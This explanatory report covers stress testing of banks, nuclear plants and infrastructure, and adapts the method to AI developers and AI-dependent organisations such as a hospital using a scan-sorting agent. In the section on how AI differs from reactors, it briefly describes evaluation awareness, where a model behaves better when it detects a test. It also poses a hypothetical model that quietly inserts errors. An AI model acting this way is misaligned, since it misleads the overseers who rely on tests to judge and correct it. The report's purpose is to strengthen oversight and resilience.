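# Stress tests for AI developers and for organisations that depend on AI

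## What a stress test is

A stress test assesses whether a system or an organisation would keep working through a specified, hypothetical severe event. The tester describes the event, works out how it would affect the tested party and compares the outcome with a pass mark set beforehand. A party that falls short has to repair the weakness. American bank supervisors ran their first large test of this kind in 2009, during a financial crisis, and later made it annual. European nuclear regulators assessed reactors in a similar way after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In 2026 financial regulators began adding scenarios about artificial intelligence to their tests, and some writers now want stress tests for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

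### The seven parts

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), was at the Treasury when the government designed the 2009 test. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) lists five elements of that test: a severe but plausible scenario, models that turn the scenario into losses for each bank, the amount of capital each bank needs to get through it, public disclosure, and the supervisors' own judgement of how well each bank plans. The law decides who takes a bank stress test and who grades it, so Barr could leave those out. Nobody has decided either for AI, so a definition that covers AI has to include both, which makes seven parts. The table compares each part with the bank test of June 2026, as the Federal Reserve (2026) reported it.

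| Part | What it is | In the 2026 bank test |
|---|---|---|
| Tested party | The system or organisation whose survival is in question | 32 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets |
| Scenario | The chain of adverse events that the party must face | Unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, share prices by 58% |
| Method | The calculation, simulation or live trial that turns the scenario into an outcome | The Federal Reserve's models project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters |
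| Pass mark | The level of remaining capital, service or safety below which the party fails | A capital ratio of 4.5% |
| Reviewer | A person or body, other than the tested party, that sets, checks or judges the test | The Federal Reserve |
| Disclosure | What outsiders learn | The scenario, an account of the models, and results bank by bank |
| Consequence | What the party must do, or may no longer do, because of the result | Normally a new capital requirement; in 2026, none |

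An exercise is a stress test if it has a tested party, a scenario, a method and a pass mark. Who reviews the test, what is disclosed and what consequences follow determine whether outsiders have reason to believe the result and whether anything changes because of it.

Scenarios are usually meant to be "severe but plausible", which means worse than recent experience but not something experts could dismiss as impossible. That standard leaves testers a lot of discretion, and their choices can affect the result more than the condition of the organisation being tested. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 test, the banks' projected losses totalled nearly $708 billion and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, with every bank staying above the minimum. The fall was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in 2024. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) attributes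 the smaller fall largely to the test's design rather than to stronger banks. The models count the extra income that banks earn when interest rates are high, but miss much of the damage that high rates do to the value of bonds the banks already own. The scenario also always has interest rates falling in a recession, so the test never combines high unemployment with high rates. The Federal Reserve's breakdown is consistent with at least part of this explanation, as projected loan losses rose in 2026 but higher projected interest income helped offset them.

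### A worked example: how much capital a bank must hold

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so the bank can lose it and still repay depositors and lenders. Supervisors measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, after weighting each asset by risk. Treasury securities are weighted at zero, most mortgages at half their value and most corporate loans at their full value.

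An invented bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. Under the scenario, the ratio falls to 9.5% at its lowest point, well above the 4.5% minimum, so the bank passes. The Federal Reserve also uses the size of the drop to set the bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold above the minimum in ordinary times.

The formula stands in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). Subtract the lowest projected ratio from the starting ratio, which here gives 2.5 percentage points. Add four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets, because money that has gone to shareholders can no longer absorb losses; if this bank plans to pay out $6 billion, that is another 0.6. The buffer is the total or 2.5%, whichever is larger:

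buffer = max(12.0 − 9.5 + 0.6, 2.5) = 3.1%

The bank must therefore hold 4.5% plus 3.1%, or 7.6%, which comes to $76 billion. (The eight banks whose failure would most endanger the world's financial system must also hold a surcharge.) If the bank starts with exactly 7.6%, paying its dividends brings it down to 7.0%. It can then lose 2.5 points in the scenario and still be in business with the minimum of 4.5%.

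A bank that falls below its requirement can stay open, but it gradually loses the freedom to pay its shareholders. Under the Federal Register's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020), the rule that created the buffer, limits on payouts tighten automatically as the ratio falls towards the minimum, and a bank in the bottom quarter of its buffer can generally pay out nothing. For the invented bank, that means a ratio below about 5.3%. The limits are a response to the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when, according to the Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, some banks kept paying dividends and discretionary bonuses while their finances deteriorated.

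The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists 33 banks, 14 of which have the minimum capital buffer of 2.5%, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American arm, must hold a buffer of 11.5%. A somewhat worse stress test result may not raise the buffer of a bank at the minimum.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts with the 2028 tests. Suppose the invented bank's drop then grows from 2.5 points in one year to 4.5 in the next. Based on the latest test alone, its buffer would rise to 5.1%. With averaging, it would rise to 4.1%, then reach 5.1% a year later if the bad result repeated. Averaging gives banks steadier requirements,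 but the Levy Economics Institute objects that when risk builds year after year, the requirement will lag behind it.

### Who and what an AI stress test would test

Bank supervisors can measure every kind of loss, from bad mortgages to a trading blunder, by how much it lowers a bank's capital ratio. AI has no common measure for an hour without service, a stolen model and a wrong instruction that reached a patient. An AI stress test therefore first has to define whose survival it is testing and what counts as survival.

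A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software, websites or payment accounts, often without a person approving each step. Its mistakes can therefore take effect and spread before anyone notices them. An AI-dependent organisation is one that could not deliver an important service for long if its AI systems stopped or went wrong. Many organisations use AI without depending on it in this sense, such as a law firm whose staff could go back to drafting by hand for a fortnight. But a payments company that has dismissed its fraud checkers may be in serious trouble within hours of an outage. An organisation can also depend on AI through a supplier without knowing it.

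Suppose a frontier developer discovers that its most widely used model has been inserting small errors into a fraction of its answers for weeks, and withdraws the model the same afternoon. This would put four things under stress.

The first level of a stress test examines the AI system, including the conditions under which the model misbehaves and whether the filters and monitors around it catch the errors. The "alignment stress tests" that some AI researchers run to look for hidden misbehaviour in a model cover only this level. The next level is the developer, which has to notice the problem, find the authority and the courage to withdraw a profitable product, warn its customers, and pay its bills while the income is gone. Users have to keep working when the model is unavailable. For example, a hospital group that relies on an agent to sort incoming scans by urgency must still find the urgent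 ones. The state has to learn which hospitals, banks and power companies used the model, and it needs the legal powers and spare capacity to help those that cannot cope.

Passing a stress test at one level is little evidence of how the other levels would do. A model could pass every test of its behaviour and still become unavailable to the hospital because of a fire in a data centre. One party's success can also cause problems for another. A developer that can shut down a faulty model within an hour has done well in its own test, but its customers then have only an hour to prepare for an outage. If thousands of organisations rely on the same model, they all get that notice at once and try to hire the same temporary staff, a problem that a test of a single hospital would not reveal.

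### How it differs from the tools AI developers already use

AI developers and public bodies already have several ways to look for problems, and people sometimes call all of them stress tests. The example of the hospital's scan-sorting agent shows how they differ.

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. The hospital's supplier might give the agent a thousand old scans and count how many of the urgent ones it ranks near the top. A score of 99% would be useful to know, but it doesn't measure how the hospital would cope on a day when the agent is unavailable.

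Red teaming tests whether an attacker can make the system fail. People playing the attacker might falsify a referral letter so that the agent moves a healthy patient to the front of the queue. They choose their own method of attack and need only one flaw to succeed. If they find none, the system may be sound, or they may have run out of time.

In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through a simulated crisis, mainly to find out whether people know their roles, such as who telephones the supplier and who may cancel routine appointments. These exercises are cheap and reveal embarrassing gaps. Their weakness is that a participant can say the hospital would bring in more radiologists, and the discussion moves on without anyone checking how many there are.

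A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The supplier's safety case might argue that the remaining risk is acceptable because the agent rarely misses an urgent scan and a doctor reviews every scan within a day. A stress test checks whether the risk is still acceptable if one of those claims fails, for example because the doctors cannot keep up. The result may become evidence in the safety case, or it may show that the argument fails.

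In a stress test, the hospital's regulator could specify that the agent goes offline at eight o'clock on a winter Monday and stays off for three days. To pass, the hospital must have a radiologist read every urgent scan within four hours of its arrival. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty scans arrive each hour for ten hours. Without the agent, nobody can tell which scans are urgent, so the radiologists must read them all in order of arrival, and each reads ten an hour. With four radiologists on duty, the queue grows by ten scans an hour, the last patient of the day waits two and a half hours, and the hospital passes the first day. With three, the queue grows by twenty an hour, patients who arrive after two in the afternoon wait more than four hours, and by six o'clock the wait is nearly seven. The hospital would therefore fail if one of the four radiologists were off sick. None of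 the other four methods is designed to reveal this. The hospital could fix the problem by having a fourth radiologist on call or a simple manual way of flagging urgent scans, neither of which depends on the quality of the AI.

### Hard cases

Practice is less tidy than these definitions. A ministry might spend a day rehearsing a national AI failure, with a detailed scenario, real officials making real telephone calls, and outside observers taking notes and drawing up lessons. But no one has said beforehand what would count as failing. If the officials take nine hours to find out which hospitals have lost service, the observers can call that slow, but the ministry can still describe it as a valuable learning experience. However realistic, this is an exercise, which may be what the ministry needs. It would be a stress test if the ministry had committed in advance to a target, such as listing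 all the affected hospitals within two hours.

The second case looks stronger. A developer hires a red team to attack a new model before release, and the company's rules say that if the attackers get past the safeguards within two weeks, the release waits until engineers have fixed the weakness. This exercise has a tested party, a pass mark and a consequence that costs the developer money, which is more than many official exercises have. But it lacks a scenario. The attackers look for any way in under normal conditions, and nobody has specified a severe event that the safeguards must survive, so it is red teaming with a release rule. The developer could turn it into a stress test by specifying adverse conditions, for example that the attackers hold a stolen employee password, the main monitoring system is down and the security team is at half strength. Red teaming would then be the method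 for testing whether the developer's defences hold under those conditions.

The Federal Reserve's own 2026 test is awkward for a different reason: its usual consequence was suspended. In February 2026, four months before the results came out, the board voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 so that the public could first comment on the models. The banks went through the full scenario and their individual results were published, but no requirement changed. The exercise still met the definition of a stress test. Barr would go further and permanently end the automatic link between test results and capital requirements. Under his proposal, the board would raise the fixed capital requirements to make up the difference, use the tests to inform supervisors, and impose an individual requirement on a bank only in exceptional circumstances. A bad result would still reach someone with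 the power to act on it, but that person would decide whether to act.

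## How disaster stress tests work, and what carries over to AI

In Europe's nuclear stress tests, regulators had to decide what to do about a bad result, because no penalty was automatic. The tests followed the accident of 11 March 2011 at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power for the cooling systems and three reactors melted down. Regulators had no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio for comparing plants, so they assessed how long a plant could keep its fuel from overheating and what the staff could do in the meantime.

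### Taking away the defences

The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) agreed a stress test specification with the European Commission in May 2011. *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), from the Belgian regulator FANC, follows the European text closely but adds terrorist attacks, which the other regulators had kept out of the safety tests.

Engineers normally design a reactor to survive events up to a chosen severity, such as the strongest earthquake they expect in 10,000 years. The stress test covered what would happen beyond that severity. Operators had to assume that the plant's defences failed one after another, "irrespective of the probability". After Fukushima, there was reason to distrust such probabilities. *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (European Commission, 2012) attributes the underestimate of the tsunami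 hazard there mostly to human and organisational failings.

For electricity, an operator first assumed the loss of the grid, then of the ordinary backup generators as well, then of every other backup except the batteries. For cooling water, it assumed the loss of the river or sea, then of any alternative, such as a lake. Finally, it assumed the loss of power and the main source of water together. At each step it had to report how long the plant had before serious fuel damage became unavoidable, which equipment and people could prevent the damage, and how long they would need.

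It also had to look for cliff edges, points at which slightly worse conditions cause a much worse outcome. Floodwater just below the top of a dyke does no harm, but a few centimetres more may flood the pumps behind it. Similarly, instruments running on a battery work normally until it runs out.

The specification required operators to assume that heavy equipment could not reach the site for 72 hours, and that even light portable equipment would take 24. If one event could plausibly disable several reactors on a site, operators had to assume that it affected them all, so they could not plan to use one reactor's generator to supply another.

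The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) gives typical times for a plant that has lost the grid and all its backup generators:

| Reactor type | Time until the core overheats if staff take no countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors | 30–40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactor | 1–4 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor | About 10 hours |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor | More than 10 hours |

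For most of these reactors, outside help would come too late, so the staff would have to manage with what was already on the site, which many could do. Diesel-driven pumps that need no electricity can keep some reactors cool for more than 72 hours, and pumps from the fire-fighting system can extend that to eight or ten days. The batteries that run the instruments were typically designed to last one to three hours, though some plants had tested theirs and expected six to nine. The board warned against ranking plants by these times, because some operators had made more cautious assumptions than others.

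### What the tests found

The exercise covered 165 reactors: 132 operating in the European Union, 13 that closed while it was under way, 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland. Operators assessed their own plants and national regulators checked the assessments. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the regulators' reports. They sent over 2,000 written questions, met for two weeks in Luxembourg and visited each of the 17 participating countries. A regulator could comment on the draft report about its country, but the visiting team decided the final text.

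National regulators concluded that no plant had to shut down for technical reasons, but nearly all needed improvements, and the European Commission counted hundreds. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power, cooling water or both. Ten reactors had no on-site instruments to measure earthquakes. Many plants had still not made changes that governments had agreed after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The Commission estimated that the upgrades would cost €10–25 billion.

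The peer reviewers recommended common European guidance on natural hazards, a review of those hazards at least every ten years, and urgent work on the containment buildings that keep radioactive material in. They also recommended equipment that would survive an extreme event, such as pumps and generators in bunkers. Over a third of European plants had chosen to build a "hardened core", a small independent set of safety systems that can withstand far more severe events than the rest of the plant.

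The reviewers also found that many countries had not carried out the test as written. The specification told operators to raise the flood level step by step until something failed. Only a few countries did this, and many others argued that such a flood was too unlikely to consider, which was the argument the method was meant to exclude. Nearly half the countries did no proper analysis of how far their plants could withstand earthquakes beyond the design level, and cited general safety margins instead. Experienced engineers found it hard to ignore probability, even with a written instruction to do so and an international team checking their work. The Stress Test Peer Review Board asked regulators to have the missing flood tests done, because the exercise was practicable and readily produced useful improvements.

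Critics thought the whole design was too lenient. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the tests left out ageing equipment and faults in the original design, and that they had no criteria for passing or failing. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, reprinted the second objection, which is largely right. The specification made clear that failure meant damage to the fuel, but it did not set how many hours of margin were enough. By the definition used above for banks and hospitals, the nuclear tests therefore had only half a pass mark. A plant with 40 minutes of margin and one with ten hours could both stay open, and each national regulator decided what to require of them.

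The tests did have follow-up. Each country drew up an action plan, and ENSREG's *Nuclear safety stress tests* describes a system of progress reports, usually every two years. ENSREG was still publishing them in 2023, twelve years after the accident.

### From reactors to dams, ports and pipelines

The European Union then paid for a research project, STREST, to extend stress tests to other infrastructure. Esposito, Stojadinović and colleagues, in *A risk-based multi-level methodology to stress test critical infrastructure systems*, set out the method. Its difficulty was that the owner of a small port has neither the money nor the specialists of a nuclear operator, so they offered three levels of test:

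- Level 1 checks each component separately against one hazard, for example whether a storage tank meets the current earthquake code. Every owner must do this, and five or six people can manage it.
- Level 2 examines the whole system under one hazard, including the ways in which one component's failure disables others.
- Level 3 does the same for several hazards together, such as an earthquake that also causes a tsunami. It may need up to 20 experts.

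A cheap analysis could tempt an owner who hoped to miss something, so the method includes a penalty. The team scores how detailed its models and data are and compares the score with the minimum for the level it has chosen:

penalty = max(required detail − actual detail, 0)

In the paper's illustration, using ordinary design-code methods where the level calls for the most advanced ones carries a penalty of 0.4. The penalty widens the uncertainty around the estimated losses, so very large losses look more frequent and the grade may fall. An owner can avoid the penalty by doing better work.

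The grades are AA (negligible risk), A, B and C (intolerable risk). An owner who gets a B faces a stricter boundary between B and C in the next test. After a C, the next test comes sooner and a B is no longer available, so the owner must repair the installation well enough to earn an A or eventually close it.

The researchers tried the method on a refinery in Sicily, a conceptual Alpine dam, an oil pipeline in Turkey, a Dutch gas network, the port of Thessaloniki and an industrial district in Tuscany. They did not try it on an electricity grid, although failures there spread especially fast. The teams had trouble deciding how much risk was acceptable, and most resorted to expert judgement.

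STREST also departed from the nuclear method in a way that matters for AI. The nuclear operators assumed that defences failed and asked what happened next, whereas Esposito and colleagues estimate how often losses of each size will occur, which requires a record of past events. Such a record exists for natural hazards, and STREST's *Final Report Summary* cites databases with 79 industrial accidents triggered by earthquakes between 1930 and 2007, and 272 triggered by floods between 1960 and 2007.

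### Recovery as well as breakage

Most of these tests end when something breaks. Linkov, Trump and colleagues (2022) argue in *Resilience stress testing for critical infrastructure* that such tests are of limited use, because they show which components are weak but not whether the system can recover and adapt. They propose testing both.

Measuring initial breakage and measuring total lost work can give opposite results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a storm cuts one port's capacity by 80% and the port recovers steadily over five days. It loses the equivalent of two full days' work (half of 0.8 × 5). A second port loses only 40% of its capacity but recovers steadily over 30 days, because the one firm that can repair its cranes is busy elsewhere. It loses six days' work. The second port does better on a test of breakage, but its customers would be much better off with the first.

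*A scoping review and stress testing framework for High Impact Low Probability events* (Cheshomi, Aydin and Comes, 2026) reviews published methods for stress testing infrastructure and finds that most cover a single sector, start from a particular hazard, and pay too little attention to recovery and to failures that spread between sectors. Few involve the people who would have to respond.

### Two rehearsals before the real event

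Emergency planners do involve those people, and twice they rehearsed a disaster shortly before it came.

In July 2004 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gathered officials in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, which sent water over the levees and flooded New Orleans. The planners projected more than 60,000 deaths. The officials began writing plans for rescue, shelter and medical care, but FEMA postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money, and the plans were still drafts when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005. Rescuers did use one idea from the exercise when they dropped people on the nearest high ground and went back for more, but the buses that should have taken those people onward came days late. Congressional inquiries in 2006 treated Pam as a clear warning and found that governments had only partly applied its lessons.

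In October 2016, more than 950 British officials and health workers spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and named social care as one of the weak points. Officials then drafted emergency legislation that later served as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But by June 2020 they had completed only eight of the report's 22 recommendations, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union had taken staff away. The government did not publish the report until October 2020.

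In July 2024, the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Cygnus shows how even a realistic exercise can leave such a gap. Its scenario opened in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, so participants didn't have to work out how to contain it by mass testing, tracing and isolation.

According to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) progress update, the inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves. Exercise Pegasus followed in autumn 2025, with thousands of participants and every government department. Parallel Parliament (2025), a record of proceedings at Westminster, reports that the three main days covered a disease's emergence, containment and mitigation in turn, and that the government planned a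 further phase on recovery for 2026. That design fills the main gap in Cygnus. It is harder to judge whether the government will act on the results, because the full report is not due until winter 2026, though the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March, draws on early findings.

The Pam and Cygnus exercises both revealed serious weaknesses that governments were slow to fix. The nuclear tests used less complete scenarios in some countries but led to more building work, probably because a regulator can withhold a nuclear operator's licence. When a government tests its own disaster response, nobody in particular holds it to account until a disaster happens.

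### What carries over to AI

Assuming that defences have failed is the easiest part of nuclear stress testing to apply to AI, because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the failure is. The hospital that loses its scan-sorting agent needs four radiologists to stay within its four-hour limit. A nuclear-style test would remove the agent first, then the supplier's backup, which may run on the same faulty model, and then the radiologists, one at a time.

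With three radiologists left, the hospital starts to break the limit six hours after the agent fails. With two, that happens after 2 hours and 40 minutes, and with one, after an hour. The cliff edge therefore lies between four radiologists and three. Managers have to find help before the limit is broken, so an agency that needs five hours to send a radiologist can help in time only if the hospital has three left.

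Nuclear operators also compared the time they had left with the time help would take to arrive. A frontier developer could do the same in a test that removes its monitors, filters and key staff in turn (a later section gives a worked example). The AI counterpart to the hardened core is a way to shut the model down that does not depend on the model or on any system it can reach.

Testing for cascading failures is harder to carry over to AI. The nuclear tests mostly covered only the plant sites, although 111 reactors in the European Union had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres, and campaigners had asked for a test of off-site emergency plans. An AI test that covered only the developer would have the same gap. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that British plans are still largely written for one emergency at a time, such as a power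 cut or a cyber-attack, and neglect emergencies that coincide or set each other off. The failure of a widely used AI model could cause several emergencies at once.

### Where an AI system differs from a reactor

An AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. People do this too. The main dates of Pegasus were public beforehand, so participants could clear their diaries. But in a flood or nuclear test, only the people can react to being tested, because dykes and nuclear equipment behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. With AI, test results for the technology itself may also be unreliable. This problem affects only tests of the model's behaviour. A hospital that switches its AI agent off for three days learns how it copes without the agent, even if the agent could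 tell that it was a test.

Speed is a practical obstacle to using this kind of test for AI. The nuclear operators assessed their plants as they stood on 30 June 2011, and the peer reviewers reported ten months later. Ten months is a short time for reactors, which run for decades, but an AI developer may well have replaced its model by then. The Stress Test Peer Review Board also said its review took too many people to repeat often. Detailed testing of an AI model has to be quick enough, and need few enough people, that testers can repeat it whenever the model changes substantially. A slower review could still examine what changes less often, such as who has the authority to withdraw a product.

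Reactors also differ from one another, as the range from 30 minutes to more than ten hours shows, so many would keep running if one design had a flaw. Thousands of organisations, however, may use identical copies of one AI model and encounter the same flaw on the same day. The nuclear tests' assumption that one event hits every reactor on the site would have to extend to every customer of the model, wherever they are. Identical copies also help, because testers can push a thousand of them to failure, which nobody can do with reactors, and a successful repair can reach every customer within hours.

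The lack of an accident record is a harder problem. STREST had decades of floods and earthquakes to draw on. Without a similar record, a figure such as "once in 10,000 years" would be a guess for an AI system, and a grade based on it would look more precise than it was. This favours the nuclear method over STREST's, but the nuclear method depends on physics. Engineers know how much heat a reactor gives off after shutdown, so they can calculate when the water will boil away. Nobody has a comparable formula for how quickly a misbehaving AI agent does damage. Testers can calculate how much time a hospital has after losing its agent, but if the agent stays on and goes wrong, they can at best measure the time left in simulations.

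The nuclear tests also assumed that the plant's design was sound and that trouble would come from outside, as an earthquake or a flood. Greenpeace's objection to this is stronger for AI, because the fault may well lie in the model itself. A test of external shocks alone, such as a fire in a data centre, would leave out much of what people worry about.

### Does AI need its own tests?

Many emergency planners prefer "all-hazards" planning, which prepares for consequences such as lost power or overcrowded hospitals, whatever caused them. Trump, Mitoulis and colleagues call this kind of resilience "threat agnostic". The approach suits AI well in one respect, since nobody can list all the ways an AI system might fail. A hospital that loses its scan-sorting agent needs radiologists whether the cause is a faulty model, a cyber-attack or a cut cable. A separate AI plan could easily end up unconnected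 to other resilience plans. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee complains that Britain already has dozens of resilience committees and plans, most of them unconnected, and holds that the same mindset should apply to a war, a power cut or a pandemic.

The case for separate tests is that general plans rest on specific assumptions, which planners may not notice until an emergency doesn't fit them. Britain's pandemic planning, for example, looked general but turned out to be about influenza. Plans for a national emergency may assume that the event ends by itself, as a flood does, and that the responders' tools still work. A faulty AI model, however, keeps doing damage until someone identifies and stops it, and the officials trying to do so may be relying on the same model to summarise their reports.

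All-hazards planning probably covers most of the response, including spare staff, manual procedures and ways of reaching the public, so building these again for AI would be wasteful. Tests specific to AI are worthwhile where the cause changes what people must do: noticing that a model has gone wrong, finding out who uses it, stopping it and deciding when to bring it back. The decision to bring it back is easy to overlook because after a flood anyone can see that the water has gone. Before the hospital switches its agent on again, someone has to show that the fault is gone, and the hospital will probably have to rely on the developer for the evidence.

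## How to choose scenarios for events that have never happened

After Fukushima, nuclear regulators knew that the events they feared most were the loss of power and the loss of cooling water. Anyone testing a hospital, a bank or an AI developer first has to decide what should go wrong, and has no record to work from if the event has never happened.

The usual standard, "severe but plausible", leaves room for disagreement. In *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, Mokinski (2017) calls a scenario severe if the tester should expect it to hurt the tested party, and plausible if its probability is "non-negligible". But experts may disagree about whether a chance of one in a thousand is negligible. Making a scenario more severe also tends to make it less likely, so testers usually have to trade plausibility for severity. In practice, many testers rely on past events, because a repeat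 of the last crisis sounds plausible to everyone, while someone who proposes an unprecedented event has to defend it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors and put much of the money into bonds. Bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose steeply in 2022. Most of the bank's deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 and 10 March 2023 they withdrew it faster than the bank could raise cash, and the Californian regulator closed the bank.

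The bank's capital had looked healthy. Its parent company reported a capital ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, and the rules allowed it to leave out the fall in value of bonds it had not yet sold. The Federal Reserve calculated in its review of the failure that counting losses on the bonds available for sale would have lowered the ratio to 10.4%, still far above the minimum. Neither figure included losses on the bonds that the bank meant to keep until they matured.

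The same review sets out which stress tests applied to the bank:

| Test | Did it apply? |
|---|---|
| Annual test run by the bank itself | From 2014 to 2018, when a change in the law ended it |
| The Federal Reserve's own test | Not yet: the first was due in 2024 (2020 under the earlier rules) |
| Capital plan covering stressful conditions | From 2022 |
| Quarterly test of whether its cash would last through a crisis | From the third quarter of 2022; the bank held too little to meet its own test |

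The bank was falling short on the most relevant test when it failed, but it had never faced the test that supervisors relied on most. The Federal Reserve thinks the earlier rules might have helped, partly because they would have required the bank to devise scenarios for its own risks.

The Federal Reserve's scenarios probably would not have exposed the problem. According to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023), nearly all of them, except in 2013 and 2015, combined a recession with falling inflation and sharply falling short-term rates. Bonds generally gain value when rates fall, so a test in 2020 could easily have made Silicon Valley Bank look safer than it was. Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* (2023) notes that the test results released in June 2023, three months after the bank failed, still assumed falling rates.

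### Searching for the worst plausible case

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposed replacing hand-picked scenarios with a search. The tester decides how far from normal conditions a scenario may go, and a computer looks for the scenario within that distance that causes the largest loss.

They measure each shock in standard deviations, the typical size of its fluctuations, and allow for correlation, the tendency of some shocks to occur together. If r is the scenario, μ is average conditions and S is the covariance matrix (a table of how much each shock varies and how closely each pair moves together), the distance is

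distance = √((r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ))

A scenario is plausible enough to consider if this distance is at most a chosen number k. A higher k admits scenarios that are worse but less plausible.

When the loss is simply a weighted sum of the shocks, with weights w, the search has an exact answer, measured from the average loss:

worst loss = k × √(wᵀSw)

The square root is the standard deviation of the loss, so the worst loss is k standard deviations above the average. Suppose a hospital has a main AI supplier and a backup, and each can suffer a shock with a variance of 1. Each unit of shock to either supplier causes the hospital one unit of loss, and the tester sets k at 3. Then wᵀSw is 2 plus twice the correlation between the two shocks.

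| | Independent shocks | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the loss | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Size of each shock in the worst scenario | 2.12 | 2.85 |
| Worst loss when k = 3 | 4.24 | 5.69 |
| k needed for a loss of 6 | 4.24 | 3.16 |
| Chance of a loss of 6 or more, if shocks follow a normal distribution | About 1 in 90,000 | About 1 in 1,300 |

The last two rows reverse the test, starting from a loss of 6, which might be the point at which the hospital has to turn patients away, and showing how extreme conditions must be to cause it. If the backup supplier uses the same model as the main one, so that their failures are closely correlated, that loss becomes about 70 times as likely.

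The example also shows why a tester should not shock one factor and hold the others fixed. With a correlation of 0.8, a shock of 2 to the main supplier alone causes a loss of 2 and lies at a distance of 3.33. If the backup also moves by 1.6, the expected amount given the correlation, the loss is 3.6 and the distance is 2. Holding the backup fixed therefore makes the scenario both milder and less plausible.

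Breuer and colleagues tried their search on a sample portfolio of Swiss franc loans worth €1 million. The bank would normally expect a profit of about €16,000. In a hand-picked recession in which the economy shrank by 3%, the profit was still €15,950. At the same distance from normal conditions, the search found a scenario in which the bank lost €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required for such loans.

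The main danger was a large rise in the franc, which would increase the borrowers' debts in euros until many could not pay. A small rise made the loans slightly more profitable, so a bank that tested only small movements would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Testing one shock at a time would also have understated the danger. In a somewhat milder version of the worst case, at a distance of 4, the exchange rate alone accounted for 65% of the loss, and each of the other shocks alone accounted for almost nothing. The rest of the loss occurred only when the shocks were combined.

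### When nobody knows the odds

To use this method, a tester needs a list of possible shocks, an estimate of how much they vary and how they move together, and a way to turn them into losses. Economic statistics supply most of this for a loan portfolio. Outage records could do the same for some AI failures, since online services go down often enough for customers to count the outages. But there is hardly any record of a widely used model giving wrong answers unnoticed for weeks. The tester would therefore have to guess the correlation between failures at the hospital's two suppliers, and that guess could change the estimated likelihood of disaster 70-fold.

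A more elaborate risk model does not remove the difficulty. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee calculate the expected harm from an AI agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far the harm spreads. They also show that when many agents share one AI model, adding more agents does not dilute the risk from a fault in it, which is a good reason to include shared models in a scenario. But they use illustrative numbers throughout and call fitting their risk model to real data the "central open problem".

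Bank supervisors have a similar problem with wars and trade disputes. Grünbichler (2026) argues in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price* that only a market could determine what insurance against such events should cost, and that no such market exists.

### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that would cause it. In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, described such tests as a way to uncover hidden risks, and suggested starting from insolvency, a shortage of cash or a breach of capital requirements.

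Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, look for the most probable scenario that would push a bank below a chosen capital ratio, then collect others that are almost as probable but may involve quite different events. Their method again requires a probability distribution. For most AI failures, the only reverse test available is a simpler kind that relies on expert judgement.

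At the hospital with the scan-sorting agent, failure means that an urgent scan waits more than four hours. This could happen if the agent is unavailable while fewer than four radiologists are on duty. It could also happen if the agent is running normally but marks an urgent scan as routine, which leaves it at the bottom of the list however many radiologists there are. The tester then looks for causes. A data-centre fire, an unpaid bill or the developer's decision to withdraw the model could make the agent unavailable, and a bad update could make it rank scans wrongly. A tester who started with an outage might never have thought of the wrong ranking.

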